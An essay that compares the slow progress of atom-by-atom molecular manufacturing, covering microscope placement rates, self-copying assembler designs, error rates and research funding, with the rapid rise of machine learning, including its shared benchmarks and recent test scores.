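A machine that builds atom by atom has to place enough atoms to make something, as well as put each one in the right place. One of the most automated machines for this work is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its software controls an STM that slides carbon monoxide molecules over a copper surface at 9.7 kelvin. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. After each scan, an image-recognition program finds the molecules and another program assigns each one to a target. A reinforcement-learning program then picks the voltage, current and speed for the next move. The researchers first trained it on a record of moves with randomly chosen settings. The program earned 100 points when a molecule reached its target and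 at most 10 when it stopped short.

The software arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that makes the electrons on the copper behave like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), this took about 900 moves and 25 hours, or roughly 24 moves and 40 minutes for each molecule. Now and then the tip changed shape, molecules started moving the wrong way, and a person had to repair the tip. When the researchers switched to a new tip, they had to retrain the software.

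Automation alone has not sped up the work much. In *Autonomous Assembly of Atomically Perfect Nanostructures Using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2014), Stroscio, Celotta and colleagues reported software that placed atoms without a person guiding each one. Twelve years later, the typical microscope still has a single delicate tip that moves one atom or molecule at a time.

### How long a microgram takes

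A microgram of carbon, enough for a diamond cube about as wide as a human hair, contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. Placing them at one atom a minute, 40 times faster than Oak Ridge managed, would take 95 billion years, nearly seven times the age of the universe.

| Rate | Example | Time for a microgram with one tool | Tools needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 in 25 hours | Oak Ridge's automated STM | 3.9 trillion years | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
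| 1 a minute | A generous round figure | 95 billion years | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 100 a second | Removing hydrogen from silicon | 16 million years | 5.8 × 10⁹ |
| 1 million a second | Drexler's proposed assembler | 1,600 years | 580,000 |

In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Zyvex Labs, a company in Texas, describe using electrons from an STM tip to strip hydrogen atoms off silicon at 100 a second. This is much easier than placing carbon, because the tip never needs reloading. Even so, a square micrometre of the surface holds about seven million hydrogen atoms, and removing them all at that rate would take 19 hours. John Randall of Zyvex expects it to take more than 200 hours, based on a rule of thumb that writing slows down steeply as patterns get finer.

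Engineers can't simply run the microscope faster, because a tip that moves too fast crashes into the surface. A control circuit has to keep adjusting the tip's height to follow bumps in the surface, and the weight of the tip and the ceramic tube that moves it limits these corrections to about a thousand a second.

Smaller machinery would be quicker because a shorter arm moving at the same speed finishes each stroke sooner. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives the rule that assembly time is roughly proportional to the assembler's size. In a passage from *Engines of Creation* reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler reasons that an assembler's arm would be fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move back and forth fifty million times as often. A million operations a second would be slow for it. Even at a million atoms a second, one device would need about 1.6 billion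 years to make a gram, so a factory would need an enormous number of fast arms.

### Machines that copy themselves

Drexler's self-copying assemblers were meant to supply all these arms. His 1986 design allowed about a million atoms for an arm and 100 million for a simple computer to run it. The whole machine came to less than 150 million atoms, and he assumed a billion to leave a margin. Working at a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Starting from one machine, repeated doubling gives the 68 billion machines after ten hours that Compute! reported. Together they would weigh only about a milligram, but eight hours later the total would reach a ton. The first microgram would take about seven hours.

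Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, puts the idea in general terms. The time *g* that a machine takes to copy itself is

*g* = *s* / (*n* · *a*)

where *s* is the number of operations needed to build the machine, *n* is the number of arms it has, and *a* is the number of operations each arm carries out per second. For Drexler's machine, *s* is a billion and *n* · *a* is a million. Giving a machine a second arm doesn't help if this also doubles its size, because *s* and *n* then rise together. Specialised arms do help, since an arm that makes only one part can be both simpler and faster.

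Hall worked through two designs at opposite extremes. The simple one is a ten-million-atom arm with a receiver for broadcast instructions. It takes about 10,000 small steps to place each atom, which limits it to 100 atoms a second, so it needs 28 hours to copy itself. After 60 doublings, or 69 days, the population could place 10²⁰ atoms a second, about two milligrams of carbon. The elaborate design has around a hundred specialised mills and 2 × 10¹² atoms, and could copy itself in two milliseconds. But a single simple arm would need over 600 years to build the first one. If the arms first multiplied for 20 days, there would be 131,072 of them, and together they could build the elaborate factory in another 42 hours.

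A series of designs would be faster still. Suppose each new kind of machine is about six times as complex as the last but copies itself in half the time. Each kind makes a few copies of itself and then builds the first machine of the next kind. Each stage takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series takes about a week and a half, no matter how many designs it contains. But engineers would have to finish all the designs before the series began, so in practice the schedule depends on how quickly they can design the machines.

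### The first copy

All of these schedules begin with one working machine that can make every one of its own parts. Building Hall's simple arm with a microscope, at one atom a minute, would take 19 years, and Drexler's billion-atom machine would take 1,900. Both figures assume the builder never stops or makes a mistake, and that somebody knows how to make the parts. So far, the longest carbon chain anyone has built mechanically on silicon has four atoms. Each of CBN's tool molecules delivers carbon once, whereas Hall's arm would have to reload its tools millions of times to copy itself once.

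Partial self-replication doesn't solve this bootstrapping problem. A machine that can make 99% of its own parts can multiply only as fast as people supply the remaining 1%. If those parts have to be made with a scanning tunnelling microscope, the number of machines hardly grows at all.

Drexler pointed out that bacteria copy themselves in about a quarter of an hour under good conditions, so small self-copying machines are clearly possible. The computer scientist Nick Szabo doubted that this settled the matter. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, he notes that bacteria depend on the food web around them, and suggests that perhaps no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice. Hall's definition of a self-copying machine avoids the point about food because it lets the machine take its materials, energy and instructions from outside. Szabo's point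 about size is harder to answer, since ten million atoms is also Hall's estimate for his simplest machine. Hall complained of a "really remarkable lack of even one detailed design" for a physical self-copying machine. Nobody can say whether ten million atoms are enough until someone works out such a design down to the individual reactions.

### Other ways to multiply the tools

One alternative is to build many tips by ordinary manufacturing. The Zyvex researchers want to replace the heavy ceramic tube with tiny silicon actuators, which could respond about ten times faster and would be much smaller. They plan to go from one tip to two, then to a block of four or nine, and then to repeat the block. Each tip would need its own control circuit and signals of about 100 volts, and software would have to inspect the surface before and after each pattern. Producing a microgram a day at 100 atoms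 a second would take almost six billion tips. If each occupied a square a tenth of a millimetre wide, they would cover 58 square metres. At one atom a minute, the tips needed would cover 35 hectares. Arrays could make the tool useful for chips and quantum devices, which need few atoms, but they don't lead to a desktop factory unless the tips become far smaller.

Zyvex has also proposed using the slow tool only once, to make a master stamp from which a conventional machine can print many copies. The company has made such a stamp with lines 6 nanometres wide. Printing is fast, but a stamp copies only the outline of a pattern, not the arrangement of its atoms.

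Drexler later proposed assembly in stages, which reduces the work of joining parts, since the last machine in his car factory would make only about a thousand joins. This is partly why the Foresight Institute expects a nanofactory to finish a product made of trillions of trillions of atoms in hours or days. But molecular tools would still have to place every atom in the first stage. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* calls for millions of assembly lines working at once, and says that making the tools for them will take huge arrays of manipulators or some kind of self-copying system. The factory design therefore depends on solving the bootstrapping problem.

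Self-assembly avoids the problem because molecules in a test tube all find their partners at the same time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls this its main advantage over mechanical placement. However, self-assembled products are soft, and the risk of error grows with the number of parts. Hall proposed combining the two methods. An arm could hold a bolt up to a threaded hole and let it turn freely, and the attraction between the surfaces would screw it in. The arm would need less precision and fewer instructions. But nobody can yet build rigid three-dimensional parts like the matching bolt and hole this requires.

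### Fewer than one error in a billion

Faster machines also make mistakes faster. If each step fails with probability *p*, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

At the 93% yield of CBN's first carbon placement, fifty steps in a row would succeed about 3% of the time. An even chance of completing a billion steps requires an error rate of about 0.7 per billion steps.

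Nobody could confirm with today's equipment that a reaction fails less than once in a billion attempts. Doing so with 95% confidence would require about three billion successes in a row, which would take 5,700 years at one attempt a minute.

Some products could tolerate faults. A thick strut would probably survive a missing atom, and the Nanofactory Collaboration suggests giving each large assembly line several redundant small ones, so that one failure can't stop production. This works for errors that don't cause others, but during construction a misplaced atom changes the surface on which the next reaction has to happen, so one error can lead to more.

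The remedy is to check for errors and repair them along the way. If a machine makes parts in 50 steps, each with a 93% chance of success, and inspects them only at the end, it has to make about 38 parts to get one good one, which takes nearly 1,900 steps. If it checks after every step and can undo a failure, it needs about 54 steps, including retries. In the *Roadmap*, Randall includes error correction in his definition of digital fabrication, alongside a grid of addresses and operations that either make or break a bond. Zyvex has demonstrated all of these with hydrogen. Its researchers removed hydrogen from a silicon surface in a pattern, took an image, and found one atom missing and one that should have been removed. They replaced the first and removed the second, which left a perfect pattern.

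Errors in placing carbon are harder to repair. Cowie and colleagues counted 351 carbon placements, of which 24 went wrong. Nine of these were the stray hydrogen removals, which other researchers already know how to reverse. Eleven others left one-off features that Cowie's team couldn't trace to a particular reaction. Repairing a site requires knowing what is on it, which an STM image shows only indirectly. Removing a stray pair of carbon atoms would also be a new reaction, so somebody would have to develop a tool for it and measure its yield.

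The Oak Ridge machine avoids this difficulty because its molecules cling only weakly to the copper. If one slides too far, the software moves it again, which takes a minute. In a smaller test pattern, the researchers also accepted positions up to 0.3 nanometres off target, a full copper spacing and too far off to make a chosen bond. The strong bonds that would make a molecular machine durable also make construction errors hard to undo. In strongly bonded materials such as silicon, the *Roadmap* notes, an atom usually has to land in the right place on first contact.

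If 7% of steps fail, making a product that takes a billion steps would require checks that miss no more than about one failure in 100 million, and every repair would have to work. Checking a step currently means scanning the site again, which takes longer than the reaction. Drexler expected reactions so reliable that a factory would seldom need to check, but the best measured yields are still many orders of magnitude short of that.

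### Copying a trained model

A trained machine learning model is a list of numbers that anyone with the file can copy, so machine learning never had this kind of bootstrapping problem. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second can transmit them in about two minutes. The copy is exact because the computers check each block of data as it arrives and resend any that are damaged. The time needed to copy the weights doesn't depend on how long they took to train.

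Each running copy of a model still needs chips, which companies can't copy like files. But chip factories already existed, and they print billions of transistors at once by shining light through a mask. Developers can speed up training by buying more identical chips and dividing the arithmetic among them. A laboratory that wants to speed up mechanosynthesis has to build more microscopes, each with its own vacuum, cooling and tip.

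Small errors also do much less harm in a neural network than in a crystal. Developers routinely round a trained model's weights from 16-bit numbers, which have 65,536 possible values, to 4-bit numbers, which have 16, and the model usually gets only slightly worse. One reason is that each sum in a layer adds thousands of products, and their rounding errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the error in a sum of 4,096 products is typically about 64 times the error in a single product (the square root of 4,096), rather than 4,096 times. Some faults are serious, such as a flipped bit that turns a tiny weight into an enormous one, but most are not.

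Training tolerates errors for a different reason. Each step starts by measuring the model's current error, so later steps tend to correct a slightly wrong adjustment. Chips also fail during long runs, so developers save the weights at regular intervals. After a failure they load the last saved copy and lose perhaps an hour of work. An operator who ruins a half-built molecular part has to repair it or start again from the bare surface.

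## Was the difference money?

Many supporters of molecular nanotechnology say it stalled because nobody paid for the experiments. In 2000 the US government launched a large programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), partly on the promise of building things atom by atom, but almost none of the money went to people trying to do that. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) blames researchers on powders and nanotubes, who rushed to call their work nanotechnology once government funding was available.

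In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall, who analysed the designs for self-copying machines, argues that when a government pays for a whole field, the people who are best at politics gain control of it and keep outsiders away. He calls this the Machiavelli Effect, after Machiavelli's warning that anyone who introduces a new order makes enemies of all who did well under the old one. Nanotechnology is one example in the book, whose main thesis, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, is that growth slowed in the 1970s because energy use stopped rising.

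Hall accuses established researchers of taking over the word "nanotechnology" and of shutting out Drexler's proposal. The evidence for the first accusation is much better.

### One to a hundred nanometres

The initiative began with informal talks among federal agencies in the mid-1990s. The National Research Council traces it to a working group that the agencies formed in September 1998, which proposed a budget of half a billion dollars within six months. President Clinton announced the programme on 21 January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where Feynman had given his 1959 talk, and quoted his question about arranging atoms one by one. Clinton's budget proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million (Lane and Kalil 2005), so more than half of the programme's proposed funding was money that agencies were already spending.

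A planning document quoted in Works in Progress described the essence of nanotechnology as working "atom by atom, to create large structures". Once the programme was running, its managers defined the field by size, as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. In 2006, however, the official definition still included two other requirements: new properties that result from small size, and the ability to control matter at the atomic scale. Read strictly, the requirement for atomic-scale control would have excluded most powders and coatings. The definition in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) keeps the size range and the new properties but no longer mentions atomic-scale control.

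The size range had a scientific basis, because materials at these dimensions may become stronger, change colour or react more readily than they do in bulk. It was also easy to administer, because an official can check how big a particle is but can't easily judge whether a project will lead to an assembler. Researchers' wish for funding is enough to explain what happened. Some people suspect that "grey goo", Drexler's phrase for runaway self-copying machines, also frightened officials off, and that may have played a part.

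Fashionable fields still get classed as nanotechnology under the broad definition. The 2026 budget document presents nanotechnology as a foundation for AI and lists energy-efficient AI hardware as an example of a nanotechnology innovation.

### Where $47 billion went

The National Science and Technology Council puts total funding for the National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the $1.45 billion the president requested for 2026. Actual spending in 2024 was $2.25 billion. About a third came from the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, and most of the rest came from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the military.

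The NNI has no research money of its own. It coordinates agencies, and its budget is the sum of whatever they classify as nanotechnology. Supporters of Drexler's proposal sometimes write as though that budget were a single fund that officials diverted from him, but without the NNI, the National Institutes of Health would presumably still have paid for research on drug-carrying particles. Drexler's side lost the chance of a programme of its own, which would have cost far less than $47 billion.

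Very little of the money paid for manufacturing of any kind. Of the $1.05 billion that agencies planned to spend in 2006, $47 million was for "nanomanufacturing" and $82 million for research on nanotechnology's effects on society, including education. Agencies have also given small companies more than $2.7 billion in nanotechnology awards since 2004. The topics agencies supported in 2023 included anti-fog coatings for space helmets, greenhouse glass that improves crop yields, and printable inks made from carbon nanotubes.

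The budget tables sort spending by agency and broad purpose, so they don't show how much mechanosynthesis received. Some relevant work qualified for funding, including research on removing hydrogen from silicon with a microscope tip. Even if such work had received $100 million, which is probably an overestimate, that would be about 0.2% of total spending.

### The experiments a committee asked for

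Congress came close to ordering a direct study of Drexler's proposal. A draft of the 2003 law that gave the NNI a legal basis called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", with a timeline and research agenda if possible. According to The New Atlantis, legislators replaced the term with "molecular self-assembly" very late in the process. The magazine argued that this made the study useless, because chemists had already achieved that.

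The change of wording mattered less than the magazine feared. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the NNI, says the committee also chose to consider the broader question. The committee recommended funding experiments and suggested that researchers identify a few basic experimental steps and design "proof-of-principle" studies that would be useful in themselves.

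Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* treated the recommendation as support for the cause. But the committee wanted the money to go to people who could do experiments, a condition Drexler's side could hardly meet because most people working on mechanosynthesis were theorists without laboratories. The committee added that their calculations did not yet amount to a research plan.

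Around 2010 Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, complained in the Wall Street Journal that the government had ignored the recommendation, and Drexler supported him. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* agreed that experiments had remained scarce but doubted that money was the reason. It asked why others couldn't win grants when Philip Moriarty had won one in Britain. It also noted that Google and NASA were supporting Singularity University, which taught people about the consequences of such technologies. That point is weak, since courses cost much less than low-temperature microscopes. The point about Moriarty is better, but he already had a laboratory and years of published experiments with single molecules. Keiper's complaint, as IEEE Spectrum reports it, rests on laws and committee reports. A list of good experimental proposals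 that agencies had turned down would have been stronger evidence.

Official interest came later. In August 2015 the Department of Energy held a workshop on atomically precise manufacturing, where Drexler presented a design much closer to ordinary chemistry than his nanofactory, in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (2015). It was a box 50 to 100 nanometres across, made of protein or DNA and working in liquid. Light would drive motors that moved a tool over a surface. The tool would make one chosen site reactive, and building blocks about a nanometre wide would drift through the liquid and attach there, so the tool would not carry any material.

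Larger blocks make the vibration problem easier. Drexler calculated that with sites a nanometre apart, a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre would keep placement errors below one in 10¹⁴. An arm needs forty times that stiffness to pick out single hydrogen atoms reliably at room temperature. He advised his audience to avoid "needlessly difficult" systems. So by the time an American agency invited him to speak, he was asking for something many protein and DNA researchers might have been willing to try. The department later supported a few small projects under the same heading.

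### The money that did arrive

Private money came first. James Von Ehr, who had made a fortune in software, founded Zyvex in Texas in 1997 to build an assembler. In 2008 Zyvex Labs won a $9.7 million programme, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA and a Texas state fund, to develop manufacturing with microscope tips. Its main achievement is still removing hydrogen from silicon rather than placing carbon. The Nottingham grant, awarded the same year, was worth about a third as much.

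The largest sum came from Canadian Bank Note, a company that prints banknotes. In 2017 it bought Nanofactory Corporation, which Damian Allis, the chemist behind Somewhereville, had joined in 2008. About two years after the purchase, Canadian Bank Note announced a C$220 million project, according to Research Money's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*. In the Government of Canada's announcement, *Le ministre Bains annonce un investissement*, chief executive Ron Arends called it the largest research investment in the company's 120 years. The federal government contributed C$40 million, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*. The stated purpose was to protect banknotes and passports from counterfeiters, for example with material that only a special scanner could detect. Gordon McKechnie of Canadian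 Bank Note told Research Money that people had discussed the idea since the 1950s but "no one has been prepared to throw the money at it".

| Recipient | Funder | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI agencies, 2001–2026 | US government | Nearly US$47 billion | Mostly materials, medicine, electronics and facilities |
| Zyvex Labs, from 2008 | DARPA and Texas | US$9.7 million | Patterns in hydrogen on silicon |
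| Nottingham, from 2008 | British research council | £1.53 million | A few images of diamond, then work on silicon |
| CBN Nano, about 2019 | Canadian Bank Note and Canada | C$220 million project | First mechanical placement of carbon at chosen sites |

CBN's record is the best available test of the claim that the field was underfunded, and it partly supports that claim. The project's budget, roughly US$165 million, was more than seventy times the Nottingham grant but about a third of one percent of what American agencies have spent on nanotechnology. The basic ingredients (low-temperature microscopes, clean silicon and custom-made molecules) all existed when Clinton made his speech. If an agency had funded a team of this size in 2001, it might well have placed carbon atoms ten years earlier than CBN did.

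Money also bought a range of skills that no university group had. The June 2026 paper by Blue and colleagues lists 58 authors, whereas the Nottingham project planned for five junior researchers. CBN needed chemists to make the tool molecules, engineers to build the microscopes and theorists to interpret the images. Public money had paid for some of these people's training. Taleana Huff, for example, was lead author of the 2017 University of Alberta experiment that returned single hydrogen atoms to silicon. While Allis held a fellowship from the American intelligence agencies to study how to detect dangerous molecules, he also wrote about mechanosynthesis for a 2007 technology roadmap.

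Yet the work was slow even with a committed owner. The first experimental paper came out in 2025, seventeen years after Allis arrived, and the carbon results of Cowie and colleagues followed in 2026. How much this counts against the starvation claim depends on what the company spent before 2017, which isn't public. If it was well funded throughout, seventeen years is a long time to reach a chain of four carbon atoms. If it had little money for nine years and a lot for the next eight, the larger budget produced results fairly quickly. The second reading seems more likely, since Canadian Bank Note described the later project as its largest ever. On either reading, money explains a delay in the first step, but it can't explain the much larger distance between four carbon atoms and a factory, because nobody knows what the remaining steps would cost.

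### Why others kept their distance

In *Soft Machines*, Richard Jones argues that American politics did not hold the field back, because science is decentralised enough that a young researcher can make a career by proving a Nobel laureate wrong. The quarrels of the early 2000s were mostly American and did not bind researchers elsewhere. He also asks why China hasn't built molecular nanotechnology if it is easy.

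The British grant supports his argument, since a research council outside the United States paid for a test and the project ran into technical trouble. But other countries were less independent of the United States than he assumes. The NNI prompted governments in Europe and Asia to set up programmes, and by then the field included nanotubes and powders. His question about China shows that the technology isn't easy, which few people now dispute, but not that a well-funded attempt would have failed, because no country made one.

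In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017), Luke Muehlhauser describes how advocates of molecular nanotechnology sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and wrote dismissively about neighbouring sciences. This irritated chemists, some of whom wrongly assumed that the publicity had also brought in a lot of money. Chemists, the people the field most needed to recruit, then kept the advocates at a distance. Drexler's 1981 paper did appear in a respected scientific journal, so this criticism fits the years after *Engines of Creation* better than the field's beginning.

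Muehlhauser is "very uncertain" that any of this made much difference, and says doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth. His detailed examples of exclusion come from cryonics, where researchers who study freezing changed a professional society's rules to keep cryonicists out.

His main case study, bioethics, shows that a small sum can have a large effect. Foundations spent perhaps $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s, mostly on research centres, scholars and courses, and bioethicists took over the teaching of medical ethics in the United States. They met little competition because American doctors had largely neglected the subject. Chemists, however, were already working on how to make molecules, so anyone who proposed a new way to do it had to persuade them with experiments, which cost more than seminars.

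Private investors had other reasons to stay away. Venture funds usually want their money back within about ten years, but an assembler might need ten or twenty years of research before there was anything to sell. Even a successful pioneer might lose the profits to a later company, because people would use the first assemblers largely to make better ones. This happened in a similar way with operating systems. IBM, Bell Labs and DEC did much of the early work, and Microsoft and Apple made much of the money. Governments sometimes pay for research that investors avoid, but they have done so on the largest scale when they feared a rival, as in the Manhattan Project. No government seems to have feared that another would build assemblers first.

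Canadian Bank Note was an unusual investor because it could use an early, crude version of the technology. A pattern that nobody else can make is useful to a security printer, even in quantities too small to be worth selling as a material.

### What deep learning cost before it worked

Heavy spending before there were results did not speed up AI either. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent about $1 billion in the ten years from 1983 on machines meant to see, understand speech and drive vehicles. Much of the money went to programs built from hand-written rules and to special computers to run them, and the programme fell well short of its goals.

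Neural networks, the approach that eventually worked, received much less money than nanotechnology. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began supporting a small group of researchers under Geoffrey Hinton with well under a million dollars a year. The money mainly helped them meet and work together, while ordinary research grants paid for their students. In 2006, American agencies planned to spend over a thousand times as much on nanotechnology, broadly defined.

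A fairer comparison is between funding for neural networks and funding for mechanosynthesis. The Nottingham grant came to about £300,000 a year, similar in scale to the Canadian programme. Both supported small academic groups working on ideas that most of their colleagues doubted. Hinton's students went on to build AlexNet, while the Nottingham group got a few poor images of diamond. The size of the grants was therefore not what separated the two fields at this stage.

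The difference was partly in what the same money could buy. AlexNet trained in five or six days on two graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each. Demand from gamers did much to keep the price low, so a student could try an idea, see it fail and try another the following week. Other laboratories could buy the same cards and check the result. At Nottingham, damaged tips and poor surfaces made every attempt slow.

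Large sums quickly followed AlexNet's win. Within months, Hinton and his two students auctioned a company that had no products, and Google bought it for $44 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI's language models had begun to write fluent paragraphs. The scaling laws of 2020 then made the gains from further spending predictable. By Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends as much on compute and infrastructure about every day and a half as CBN's entire C$220 million project. The AI industry invests as much in chips and data centres about every seventeen days as the NNI's 26-year total.

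Money on this scale clearly explains why AI models improved so fast after 2020, but not why neural networks began to work, because investors arrived only afterward. Broad nanotechnology received its money before anyone could build large structures atom by atom, and researchers spent it on things they already knew how to make. Mechanosynthesis had no equivalent to training a neural network on two graphics cards. Its first convincing demonstration took dozens of specialists and an owner willing to commit C$220 million before seeing it.

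## Did measurable progress make the difference?

Google could put a price on Geoffrey Hinton's company before it had a product, partly because AlexNet's lead over its rivals was a number anyone could understand. All of them had classified the same photographs, and AlexNet had made far fewer mistakes. Potential backers of molecular nanotechnology had no comparable figure and had to judge the field from Drexler's calculations and Smalley's doubts.

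In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho attributes AI's recent rapid progress to the way its researchers share data and code and compete on common tests with public rankings. In his view, deep learning was only the method that happened to become dominant. If he is right, machine learning pulled ahead largely because its researchers could measure their progress.

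### A public dataset and a hidden test

In an earlier paper, Donoho describes how a shared task works. An organiser publishes a set of examples with the right answers, such as recordings of speech with transcripts. Entrants use these examples to build programs that do the task. A referee runs each program on a second set that no entrant has seen and automatically reports a score. The second set has to stay hidden because a program could get every published example right by memorising the answers and still fail on new ones.

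The method overcame distrust of research on machine translation and speech recognition. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, led a review of machine translation so harsh that American work on it nearly stopped. In 1969 he compared the appeal of speech recognition to funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, so the work had been "an experience, not an experiment". According to the linguist Mark Liberman, the US government funded no research on either subject from 1975 to 1986. Chemists later made similar complaints about the publicity for molecular nanotechnology.

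Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, revived the funding in 1986 by promising to measure the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, prepared the shared recordings and did the scoring. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) singled out objective performance evaluation as a feature of both programmes. Researchers at first resented being tested twice a year, but according to Liberman they were soon testing themselves every hour, and some groups took part without DARPA money.

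DARPA went on to use shared tasks for translation, recognizing fingerprints and reading printed text. In Liberman's summary of the experience, reported by Donoho, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they reach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. (An error rate that falls by a tenth each year halves in under seven years.) Liberman adds that most of the gain comes from many small improvements, and that a change of 1% can be cause for celebration.

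ImageNet's organisers applied the same method to photographs, scoring each entry on at least 100,000 pictures whose labels they had withheld. With that many pictures, chance moves a score by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so AlexNet's lead of nearly eleven points could not have been luck. The method also works for molecules. Since 1994 the organisers of the CASP contest have given entrants the amino-acid sequences of proteins and compared the predicted shapes with laboratory measurements that had not yet been published.

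### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Scores on the newest tests now rise much faster than Liberman's few percent a year. Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians created FrontierMath in 2024 because the best models were all scoring near the top of older mathematics tests. The leading models then solved under 2% of its problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of fifty harder problems. Most of the writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a program could check.

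The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that when FrontierMath Tier 4 came out, all models together had solved three of its problems, and that Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the others for decades. The later scores below also come from QbitAI, except for GPT-5 Pro's, which is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

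| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised, June 2026 | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised, June 2026 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised, June 2026 | 97.6% |

Epoch AI keeps 41 of the revised problems private, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers out of 41. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was close to his own.

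The scores at the top and bottom of the table come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June revision corrected twelve of the fifty problems and removed seven. If all nineteen had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original. The models' 5% at launch would then have been about 8% of the attainable score, which makes little difference to the comparison.

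Researchers have also begun to score AI on paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, close to the leading models' first scores on FrontierMath.

### Where scores mislead

A test stops being useful as scores approach 100%. Each of Tier 4's 41 problems is worth 2.4 percentage points, so the test can no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one. The tests replacing it use problems that mathematicians have not solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires proofs that the program Lean can check. In the first results, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved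 two and the four other systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a fixed list because companies announce their successes but not their failures, which leaves the number of attempts unknown.

A model's test score can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on unfamiliar puzzles, using the organisers' standard software, which lets a model carry its notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% with a different software connection, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure.

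Developers may also have seen a test's problems beforehand. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the 28 that the company could see (11%), so access gave no visible advantage, at least to that model.

A harder objection is that an unreliable model can still get a high score. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, but only four of them in both runs. Its score is 17% if a problem counts as solved when either run succeeded, and 8% if both runs had to succeed. The two runs used different software, which may explain part of the gap.

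Employers need a model to be right nearly every time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks and none met the standard for an employee. Expert graders can catch some of what automatic scoring misses. In October 2026, thirty reviewers marked anonymous solutions to ten problems for First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. The best system solved nine, but a third of its answers got negative average marks for their writing.

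### Did the scores cause the progress?

The case that measurable progress made the difference is strongest in speech recognition, where funding returned because the work would be scored. Scores also let researchers find out quickly which ideas worked. Someone who can copy a rival's program, change one part and see the new score the same day will try many more changes than someone who has to rebuild the rival's experiment from a written description. Since 2024, developers have also built scoring into training by using reinforcement learning to reward models for answers that a program has verified.

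Donoho makes the broader claim that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields where people applied shared tasks systematically. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because tasks with answers that can be marked automatically may also be easier to automate, which would explain both the contests and the successes. A contest can also produce little beyond a good score. Netflix paid $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, but never used the winning program.

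CASP is a difficult case for Donoho's explanation. By Donoho's own description, its participants have rigorously shared data, code and tests for three decades, yet their predictions improved gradually until DeepMind entered with overwhelming computing power and made a big jump. Neural networks also had tests to compete on long before the hardware was powerful enough for them to win. Donoho replies that other methods would have improved too with the same investment, and cites later work in which a more efficient design matched AlexNet's 2012 result. That may be so, but then the investment mattered as much as the scores. Contest scores also measure only existing systems, whereas the scaling laws of 2020 let developers predict roughly what a larger model would achieve before paying for it.

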